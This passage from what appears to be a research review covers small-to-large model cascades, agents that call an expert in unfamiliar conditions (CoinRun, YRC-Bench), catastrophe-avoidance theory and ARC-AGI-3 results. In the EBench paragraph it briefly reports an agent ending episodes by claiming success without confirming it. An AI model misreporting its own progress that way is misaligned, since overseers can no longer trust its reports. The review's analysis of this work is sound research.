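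Agreement is expensive because the small model has to answer several times even on the tasks it keeps. If it gives *n* answers per task, passes on a share *r*, and the large model costs *m* times as much per answer, the cascade costs *n* + *rm* per task. It is cheaper than the large model alone only if

*m* > *n* / (1 − *r*).

In the worked example, the large model has to cost at least 1.7 times as much as the small one for the pair to be cheaper than the large model alone. If the small model gave ten answers per task instead of one, the large model would have to cost 16.7 times as much. It actually costs 10 times as much, so the pair would cost 1,400 instead of 500.

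The same thing happened on GSM8K. With ten answers per problem, the Gemma pair got 52.8% of problems right, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone and 43.5% when problems were passed at random, but it cost 39% more than the large model. Five answers distinguished which problems to pass on about as well as ten. Combining five answers with token probabilities got 50.8% right and cost 18% less than the large model, if cost is proportional to model size.

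The lead over the large model may not hold elsewhere. The 12B model's score of 48% on GSM8K is suspiciously low, since Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, solved 83% of the problems in Wei and colleagues' tests. A 256-token limit on each answer may have cut off some of the 12B model's solutions.

### Stopping partway through an answer

A cascade wastes the small model's work on every task it passes on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposed reducing this waste with Bayesian self-escalation. The harness updates its estimate of the small model's chance of success while that model is still writing, and hands the task to the larger model as soon as the estimate falls too low.

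The estimate starts at the small model's usual success rate. Each new token comes with a signal, such as its entropy, and past attempts show how common each value of the signal is when the model ends up right and when it ends up wrong. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds of success = old odds × (frequency of the signal in successes / frequency in failures).

Suppose the model usually succeeds on 60% of tasks, so its odds of success are 1.5 to 1. A signal that is three times as common in failures as in successes lowers the odds to 0.5 to 1, or a 33% chance of success. A second such signal lowers the chance to 14%. This calculation assumes that the signals are independent given the outcome. In real text, neighbouring tokens tend to be uncertain for the same reason, so the calculation counts some evidence twice and puts the estimate too close to 0% or 100%.

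To set the threshold, let a wrong answer cost 1, handing over cost *h*, and finishing the small model's answer cost *s*. The larger model is right with probability *q* and the small one with probability *p*. Handing over costs *h* + (1 − *q*) on average, and carrying on costs *s* + (1 − *p*), so the harness should hand over when

*p* < *q* − *h* + *s*.

With *q* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.15, the threshold is 0.75 at the end of the answer, when *s* is zero. It is slightly higher at the start, because the small model still has the whole answer to write.

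This rule hands over too early, because it compares handing over now with never handing over. Generating one more token takes little compute and may show whether handing over is necessary. Shaikh therefore works backwards from the last token to find the best threshold at each point, allowing for what later tokens may reveal. He proves that, under the independence assumption, the best policy is always to hand over when the estimate falls below a threshold that depends on how much of the answer has been generated.

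The threshold is calculated from real costs, so the method breaks down if the estimates aren't well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose that at an answer's last token, the true chance of success is 0.3 but the estimate is 0.8. The harness keeps the answer because the estimate is above the threshold of 0.75. This has an average cost of 0.7, while handing over would have cost 0.25. Shaikh proves that with the simple threshold, the average loss from such mistakes is at most the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities, multiplied by the cost of an error.

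When wrong answers produce the same signals as right ones, the problem is poor discrimination, and recalibration doesn't help because it lowers the confidence estimate for both.

#### In simulation

Shaikh first tested the method on artificial data that matched his assumptions. The small model succeeded on 60% of queries and the larger one on 90%. The simple rule passed 62% of queries to the larger model at the first token and reached 93.4% accuracy. The best thresholds, which stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the final token, reached 96.0% accuracy with about three-quarters of the larger model's computation. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from the pair's higher accuracy than the larger model alone, because the simulation gave the larger model the same 90% chance of success on every query, regardless of difficulty.

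When he then made 30% of failures produce the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of queries handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

#### On real models

The only test on real models used Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and 7B on 257 short programming tasks. It replaced the token-by-token update with a simpler predictor based on running averages, and used one fixed threshold, so it didn't test the optimal stopping rule. The predictor's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end.

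The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone, and the larger one solved 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%, with the small model handing over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The experiment had no control that handed over tasks at random, but doing so for 37% of tasks should give about 69%, so choosing which tasks to hand over added roughly five or six points.

Shaikh reports that the pair used 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone. But this figure counts tokens from the 7B and 1.5B models equally, although a 7B token takes nearly five times the computation, so the pair must have used more computation than the token count reflects. Shaikh has better evidence that handing over early used 30% fewer tokens than finishing every answer first, with about the same accuracy. The claim that worse calibration reduces the benefit rests on the proof and the simulation,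 because Shaikh didn't test it on real models.

### Agents that hand over during a task

An agent can hand over a single step or the rest of the task. In *ReDAct*, the small model proposes each action, and if its token probabilities are too low, the large model chooses that action instead. Control then returns to the small model. In *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026), the small model hands over the rest of the task. A predictor adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated or invalid actions. In one run, the small model kept picking up a ladle and putting it down without washing it. The larger model took over after nine actions and finished in six more, whereas the small model alone ran out of steps.

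The table gives success rates for both methods. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, MiniGrid has simple mazes, and DABench has data analysis tasks.

| Test | Small and large model | Small alone | Random steps | Pair | Large alone | Pair's cost relative to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-80B, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 36% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-80B, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% | 29% |
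| MiniGrid | Qwen3-80B, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% | – |
| DABench | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B | 59.7% | – | 73.1% | 68.7% | 51% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B | 12.7% | – | 45.5% | 50.7% | 72% |

The first three rows are from Piatrashyn and colleagues and include a random-asking control. In the first row, calling GPT-5.2 at random steps produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points the pair gained over Qwen alone. The confidence signal added the other 3.8 points, though the margins of error are wide enough that some of this could be chance. Random calls were also slightly cheaper in total ($14.15 versus $16.25), because the signal tended to trigger calls late in failing runs, when GPT-5.2 had a long history to read. GPT-5.2 alone cost about $45, so an agent can get most of the saving without knowing its limits. The thresholds came from similar episodes, so the results are weak evidence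 about performance in unfamiliar conditions.

Lei and Huang did not compare their predictor with random handovers on real tasks, but they did compare it with handovers at a fixed point. On 274 ALFWorld tasks, the models solved 159 when the predictor triggered the handover and 137 when the small model always handed over after 16 actions, at about the same cost. The exact step mattered less: on 34 failed runs that the larger model could have solved from the start, it solved 21 when it took over at the recommended step and 23 when it took over three steps earlier.

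In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to predict from a cheap coding agent's first few turns whether it would succeed. The potential saving is large. On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 62.4% for $22.60 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% for $391.30, so each additional solved issue cost about $9. Routing based on the early turns beat random assignment at most budgets, and at some thresholds it slightly beat Gemini alone. But the predictor's AUROC was only about 0.6, and a version that read only the issue text separated successes from failures equally well but routed worse. The test set had only 100 issues, so chance may explain part of the result.

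Anthropic offers a commercial version in which the smaller model decides when to consult a larger one, and the larger model gives advice but doesn't act. In *The advisor strategy*, Claude Sonnet with Opus as adviser solved 2.7 percentage points more of a multilingual coding benchmark than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task, presumably because good advice shortened the work. This comparison with Sonnet alone doesn't show whether the pair matches Opus or whether Sonnet asks at the right moments. Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, suggests pairing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, and calls the design a poor fit for work where every turn needs the larger model.

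### When the pair beats the larger model

If the larger model restarts the tasks passed to it, a cascade can't do better on those tasks than the larger model would alone. The cascade solves more tasks overall only if the small model solves more of the tasks it keeps than the larger one would have. In the worked example, the small model solves 55 of the 60 tasks it keeps and the larger one would have solved 57, so the cascade solves two fewer tasks than the larger model would alone.

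A cascade can solve at most the tasks that at least one of its models can solve. This limit is often close to the larger model's score. In Shaikh's coding test, it was 83.3%, compared with 80.9% for the larger model. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), perfect selection among several models would have added only 1.27 points to a strong model's accuracy on mathematics problems. Agents that share a task have more room to improve on the larger model's score, because the larger model can build on the small one's progress, but the pairs' leads in the table are small. On DABench, the pair solved 49 of 67 tasks, while the larger model alone solved 46.

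In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) combined recorded runs of two models so that the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash tried each SWE-bench Verified issue first, and the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 took over if the smaller model's fix failed. The combination solved 73.4% of the issues, compared with 71.2% for the larger model alone, and used 16.4% less GPU time.

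However, the cascade detected failure by running the benchmark's own tests, which a developer with a new bug wouldn't have. The result therefore shows what a cascade could achieve with a perfect check, but doesn't show whether the small model can recognize its own failures. Zhou and colleagues credit the time limit with identifying hard tasks, but the saving was greatest with a limit of two hours, the maximum for any run, so most of it probably came from the tests. The average wait also rose from 42 to 85 minutes.

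### When the saving disappears

The savings shrink as large models get cheaper. If the large model in the worked example cost 2 instead of 10, the pair would cost 180, compared with 200 for the large model alone. It would save 10% but solve two fewer tasks. If the large model cost less than about 1.7, the pair would be the more expensive option. Similarly, when *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) recalculated a router's savings without the price differences due to model size, they shrank to about 6–12%.

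The relevant price is the full cost of a task, not the list price per token. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the example of a model that costs eight times as much per token and writes answers eight times as long, making it 64 times as expensive per request. A model with a lower list price can even cost more per task. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this happened in about a third of 336 comparisons. In *ReDAct*, Llama 3.3 70B, used as a small model, cost $29 on its own, nearly twice as much as Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2 together.

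Passing only hard tasks to a larger model can save a lot of money when the price gap between the models is large and the tasks are short. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), cascades for grading student work cut costs by 49% with GPT models and 76% with Claude models, without a statistically clear loss of grading quality.

The weaker the signal, the closer the result is to random passing, which solves 76 tasks in the worked example instead of 83. Even a perfect signal doesn't help if the larger model fails on the same tasks. In a preliminary check on questions about obscure people and things, Pishehvar and colleagues found that the two Gemma models each got 72% wrong, and the small one was never right where the large one was wrong. Neither model had the facts, so a search tool would have been more useful than a larger model.

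## Game and robot agents that call an expert in unfamiliar conditions (YRC-Bench)

Most of the model pairs in the previous section used confidence thresholds that had been set on tasks like those they later faced. An agent in unfamiliar conditions has no similar tasks on which to set a threshold, and it may be confident for the wrong reasons. Researchers have studied this problem with small agents that play video games or control simulated robots, because in a simulation they can change the conditions precisely and train an expert for the agent to call. Calling an expert helped these agents, but calls at random moments often helped as much as calls prompted by the agent's own uncertainty.

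### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a platform game with program-generated levels. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the player's only reward comes from a single coin at the end of each level. An agent trained on these levels therefore earns the same reward whether it has learned to find the coin or just to run right. If the coin is somewhere in the middle of the level, the agent jumps over it and keeps running right. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which the agent is still skilful but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

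*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help could correct the problem. One agent trained on ordinary levels, and a second, the mentor, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of these randomized levels. At any step it could call the mentor, which chose the action for that step only.

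The researchers first used the probabilities the agent assigns to its possible actions to decide when it should call the expert. They tried five measures, including the probability of the most likely action and the entropy of all the action probabilities. They set the thresholds using the agent's play on ordinary levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent called whenever its confidence was lower than it had been on 80% of the steps in those levels.

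The five measures worked about equally well. With any of them, the agent collected the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely called the expert. But it called mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and seldom when it reached the coin, so it had usually made its mistake before it asked for help.

Moving the coin seems to have hardly affected the agent's confidence. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent called the expert on almost exactly 20% of steps in the altered levels, the same rate as in ordinary ones. It would have called more often if moving the coin had made it less confident overall.

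Image classifiers can fail in the same way. *Supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has a feature that distinguishes the two animals.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unfamiliar scenes directly with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar images to points inside a small sphere. A new image's distance from the centre measures how unfamiliar it is, and the agent calls the mentor when that distance exceeds a threshold. On the raw screen image, Deep SVDD was barely better than using the action probabilities, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It worked clearly better on the agent's internal representation of the image, from the second-to-last layer of its network.

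However, a control that asked for help at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the action probabilities. The researchers suspect this is because random calls are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough for the mentor to steer the agent to the coin. The better version of Deep SVDD also called throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin. The agent therefore benefited from the mentor's skill, but there is little sign that it benefited from recognizing its own limits.

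Better-timed calls to the mentor could have helped a great deal. The researchers trained two further policies on the altered levels, with the mentor available, to decide whether the agent or the mentor should act at each step. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. The policy that received the screen image called the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other policy received only the agent's internal representation, and called on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without. It had learned to call near ledges, where many of the coins were.

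Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin. Their evidence is indirect, since a policy that can do well by detecting ledges may not use information about the coin even if the representation contains it. Training a classifier to locate the coin from the representation would be a more direct test. But the explanation is plausible, because an agent that only had to run right didn't need the coin's location. Language models' representations may be more informative, since Liu and colleagues could usually tell from a model's internal activations whether a mathematics problem was answerable.

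### The same problem in 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of experiment into a benchmark, YRC-Bench, where YRC stands for "yield and request control". An agent that has mastered its training tasks faces changed versions of them, and at each step it decides whether to act or let an expert act. The agent gets no practice with the expert beforehand, a setting that the journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls YRC-0.

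The 19 environments are three maze tasks, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one maze task, the agent trains on a 5×5 grid and is tested on an 8×8 grid. The games, including CoinRun, switch from easy to hard levels, and the coin in CoinRun is not moved. The robot meets objects with new shapes and colours. The experts for the mazes and games are agents trained on the test conditions, while the robot's expert is a program written for each task.

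#### The charge for calling

When the agent acts, it receives the ordinary task reward. When the expert acts, the agent receives

*r* = *R* − *α* × *R̄*,

where *R* is the task reward for that step, *R̄* is the expert's average reward per step in the test conditions, and *α* sets the size of the charge, from 0 to 1. At *α* = 1, an agent that always let the expert act would earn about zero.

Suppose the expert earns 8 points over 40 steps, so *R̄* is 0.2. The agent earns 4 points alone and 7 if it calls the expert on ten well-chosen steps.

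| Policy | *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 | Average over all *α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Never call | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Call on ten steps | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Always calling the expert is the best policy when the penalty for help is close to zero and the worst when it is high. The value of an expert's time varies widely between users, and a ranking based on a single penalty would depend partly on which penalty was chosen. YRC-Bench therefore tests each policy at six penalties and summarizes the results as the area under the curve of reward against *α*. Duo's *Problem setting*, which documents a software library for the same problem, adds an optional penalty for each change of control to account for the burden of the handover itself.

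#### Rehearsing with a weakened agent

Most methods have a setting to choose, such as the confidence level below which the agent calls the expert. The training tasks are poorly suited to choosing it, because an agent that has mastered them does best on them by never calling. The test conditions and the expert can't be used to choose it either, because neither is available until the test.

Danesh and colleagues solve this by simulating the test on the training tasks. A deliberately weakened version of the agent takes the agent's role, and the normal agent serves as the expert. For the robot tasks, the weakened version learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. They then use the setting that scores best in the simulation for the actual test.

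The rehearsal resembles the test only loosely. The weakened agent must score at most half as much as the normal agent on the training tasks, but it may score up to five times as much as the normal agent will score in the test. Checking the second limit also requires knowing the normal agent's test score in advance. The results favour the method because the researchers excluded environments where they couldn't meet these limits, and they note that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those environments.

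#### No consistent winner

The researchers compared 23 methods and trained or tuned more than 2,600 policies. Three methods were fixed rules: always call, never call, or toss a coin at each step. Another called at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal. Five used action probabilities or similar scores, and seven used Deep SVDD with different inputs. The other seven were "oracles", policies trained by reinforcement learning in the test conditions with the expert present. They aren't valid solutions, but they give an estimate of what is achievable.

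Excluding the oracles, no method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Calling the expert at random, at a tuned rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun study. The best signal depended on the setting, as it did with the pairs of small and large models.

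Methods that used the rehearsal came first in 14 environments, which Danesh and colleagues present as evidence that the rehearsal works. But 13 of the 16 methods used it, so they would have come first in about 15 environments if all the methods had been equally good. In the other five environments, the winner was one of the fixed rules, which ignore everything the agent observes. Another experiment provides better evidence for the rehearsal. When the researchers chose settings using real test results instead, the scores hardly improved in most environments.

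A few methods came close to the oracles in three environments. One was a maze with deadly lava, where the agent's confidence seems to have dropped at the lava's edge. In the robot tasks, even the weakest oracle beat the best other method. In box packing, the weakest oracle scored 0.83 and the best other method scored 0.73, a lead of 14%. The lead was at least 21% for separating piles, 31% for assembling kits, 35% for putting a block in a bowl and 40% for stacking a pyramid.

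Danesh and colleagues use only charts to show the scores for the agent alone and for random calling. The Duo library's documentation gives figures for two policies on CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points. *Quickstart* reports a policy labelled random, and *Train a Coordination Policy* reports one trained by reinforcement learning. Each was tested on 256 levels.

| Policy | Levels solved | Steps taken by the expert | Reward before charges | Reward after charges |
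|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled random | 69% | 36% | 6.88 | 5.73 |
| Trained | 76% | 18% | 7.58 | 7.07 |

The seven-point difference in levels solved could be chance, but the trained policy used the expert for only about 11 steps per level, compared with 26. But it had practised on hard levels with the same expert, so it is more like an oracle than an agent with no practice in asking. The "random" policy may be mislabelled, because its log lists a threshold, which a random policy wouldn't obviously need.

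#### Why the other methods fall short

Replacing the candidate policies with the oracles' policies improved scores substantially in ten of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the other methods' main weakness is their simplicity, since they compare a single score with a threshold. Choosing the threshold with real test results made little difference, which supports this conclusion. But the oracles practised in the test conditions, so the results don't show that an agent could learn a more complex policy without doing the same.

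In 15 environments, oracles did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal representation or action probabilities. This fits the CoinRun study. An agent trained only to complete tasks by itself may not represent the information it needs to decide when to ask for help.

### More varied training or a larger model

Neither study compares asking for help with giving the original agent more varied training. In the CoinRun study, the researchers trained the mentor on levels with the coin in random places, so a developer who could train that mentor could use it instead of the original agent. Asking makes more sense when the expert is a person with limited time, or when nobody knows in advance how conditions will change.

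Varied training has limits too. In older experiments described in OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, agents trained on 20,000 maze levels still did noticeably worse on new ones. Those agents had no expert to call, so the experiments can't show whether asking would have closed the gap more efficiently than more varied training.

Among 2026 tests of language-model agents, the one by Piatrashyn and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes closest to a comparison with a larger model. It uses mazes from the same collection as YRC-Bench, and on them the larger model alone did better than the smaller and larger models together. But the test didn't vary the smaller model's training, and it provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

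*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reverses the usual roles by having a general-purpose agent either control a robot directly or hand control to a smaller policy trained for robot movement. In 510 episodes with each set-up, the trained policies carried out about two-thirds of the movement steps. The number of episodes that ended early because the agent claimed success without confirming it fell from 21 to 15 with one policy and to 13 with the other. The agent used these policies mainly to carry out the work, so the experiment doesn't test whether it knew when it needed help.

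### What theory can guarantee

An agent that could cause irreparable harm, such as a surgical robot, can't learn by trying everything. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studied when asking for help can guarantee safety. Plaut also worked on the CoinRun study and YRC-Bench.

In the model, an agent faces *T* situations in turn. In each, it either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it remembers the mentor's answers and can use them later. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and the overall chance is the product of these. The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run, while the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero.

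The main assumption is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, using the mentor's action from situation *x*′ in situation *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, where *L* is a constant.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They construct a case in which the possible situations fall into many groups, and the mentor's actions in one group give no information about the others.

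Suppose there are 10,000 such groups and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It learns the right action in at most 1,000 groups and has to guess between two actions in the other 9,000, which leads to about 450,000 wrong choices. If each wrong choice has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one throughout is

(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000,

or about 1 in 77,000.

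A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent has to start with a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and the set can't be so flexible that it fits almost any pattern of behaviour. For some sets, the situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't keep choosing the hardest ones.

The algorithm then gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and usually follows a policy drawn according to the weights. It asks the mentor for help at random moments to keep learning. Together, the weighting and random requests limit the number of mistakes. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, the algorithm also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not taken in any sufficiently similar situation.

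If *n* numbers describe each situation, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks roughly in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1). The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million steps give these values:

| Numbers describing each situation | Extra risk of catastrophe | Questions |
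|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

These are rough upper limits, and a real agent might do better. But even when ten numbers describe what the agent sees, the limits allow an extra risk of more than one half and an agent that asks questions on 72% of steps. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the guarantee means little in practice unless the agent has a much more compact description of what it sees.

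That description must also preserve what matters for safety. If an agent's representation of CoinRun leaves out the coin, a level with a moved coin can look familiar, and the agent won't ask for help. The mentor must also be safe, because the agent is only guaranteed to be almost as safe as the mentor.

The theory covers avoiding catastrophe but not completing a task. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also learn to earn nearly the highest possible reward while asking fewer and fewer questions, when some actions are irreversible and it has only one attempt.

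## Learning the rules of unfamiliar games by exploring (ARC-AGI-3)

The agents in YRC-Bench could call an expert, but an agent with nobody to ask can still learn by trying things and watching what happens. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 short video games that test this ability. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In March 2026 the best language model scored 0.5%, and by November one had reached 100%. These models became better at learning from their own actions without a separate system for exploring, and they did better still when the harness let them remember what they had learned.

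### Playing and scoring

At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. Depending on the game, the available actions can include pressing one of up to five keys, undoing a move or clicking on a cell. The agent learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that the goal is to win, but not what the keys do, which shapes are objects or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

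Wasted actions lower the score. For each level an agent completes, it earns

(*h* / *a*)²,

up to a cap of 115%, where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the median for people who completed the level. Suppose *h* is 20. An agent that experiments for 20 actions and then wins in 20 more scores (20/40)², or 25%. People had to experiment too, so *h* already allows for some exploration. A run ends if the agent uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least 4%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21.

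Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so an agent can replace some experiments with thought at no cost to its score.

A score of 100% is well above what a typical person would get. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players solved every level in 145 of those attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two people solved each one.

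### One game, step by step

In the public game cd82, a player has to discover four things:

1. One key rotates a container.
2. Another key dips the container in paint.
3. The way the container faces determines where the paint goes.
4. The picture in the top-left corner is the pattern to reproduce.

The player can then plan which way to turn the container before each dip. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 solved all six levels.

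Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it discovered what the first key did by step 4 and saw the second apply paint by step 6, but never connected them to the picture in the corner. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for a game about falling sand or flooding a board with colour.

In the 160 runs that ARC Prize reviewed, the most common failure was that models saw what an action did but didn't work out the general rule. A model could even win a level and keep a wrong theory. In another game, ka59, Opus solved the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects, and Opus held on to its theory and got no further. More experiments would have helped little unless they tested that theory.

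### Systems built to explore

In the summer of 2025, before the full release, the foundation ran a competition with three public games and three private ones. The table shows how six entries did on the private games, as reported in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025).

| System | Main method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Predicts which actions change the screen | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
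| Blind Squirrel | Maps the states it has visited | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps the states it has visited | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a custom mini-language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, often crashed | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |

StochasticGoose, the winner, trained a small image network to predict which actions would change the screen and favoured those actions. In the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which objects responded.

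Blind Squirrel, which came second, built a map with each distinct screen as a point and each action as a link between two points. It dropped actions that did nothing or led in a circle. Whenever it made progress, it worked back through the map to label each screen with its distance from the success, then trained a network on these labels to rank its next actions.

Both systems treated an action as informative if it led somewhere new. This avoids many useless clicks, but it is only a rough guide to what is worth learning, because an action can change the screen without revealing anything about the goal. Neither system could reason about which of two possible rules an experiment would eliminate.

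The exploring systems completed more levels, but the language models needed fewer actions for each level they completed. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per completed level and Fluxonian about 2,400, though Fluxonian probably completed only the easier levels. Blind Squirrel ranked above Fluxonian despite a lower score because the ranking was based on levels completed, and the number of actions only broke ties. The action limits were also generous, at up to 96,000 per game according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

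ARC Prize concluded that random search could solve some of the preview games too easily. For the full benchmark, it aimed to reject levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, although it made exceptions for opening levels. The 12.58% score from 2025 is therefore not comparable with the scores below 1% that language models got in March 2026.

Later competition entries used a language model to explore. ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won a mid-2026 prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas about the rules in short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules and rejected ideas to files, so they remain available when older parts of the conversation no longer fit in the model's memory.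 The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card with no trained policy for exploring. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the result doesn't show how much the hypothesis testing contributed.

### From under 1% to 100%

General models caught up within months. The table shows their scores on 55 games that the foundation keeps off the public web.

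| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard set-up gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapted set-up also uses the developer's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarize long conversations. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that model's score.

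For the November models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the higher scores and doesn't label the set-up. Fable's 97.7% presumably comes from the adapted set-up, because it is so far above Fable's standard score. That standard score comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra's comes from ARC Prize figures quoted in another of Mowshowitz's posts.

### Better memory or a better model

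The harness accounts for only part of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to it. On the standard set-up, OpenAI's score had already risen from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. The adapted set-up added another 37 points.

OpenAI's July experiment isolates the effect of memory because it used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 25 public games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3%. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 screens at a time and would lose the results of its early experiments in a long game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth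 as much text.

Sol still scored far below the 99.9% that GPT-6 Astra later reached with similar memory, even though Sol played the public games, which are easier. So the harness alone can't explain Astra's result.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort also show how much memory matters.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Cost | Adapted set-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
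| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With reasoning turned off and better memory, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard set-up, at a lower cost. Extra reasoning helped a lot on the standard set-up, where the model kept losing what it had learned, but hardly at all with better memory. The extra reasoning may partly have been used to work out the same things again. The memory loss could also explain why low reasoning effort did worse than none on the standard set-up, because with reasoning off the model may do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

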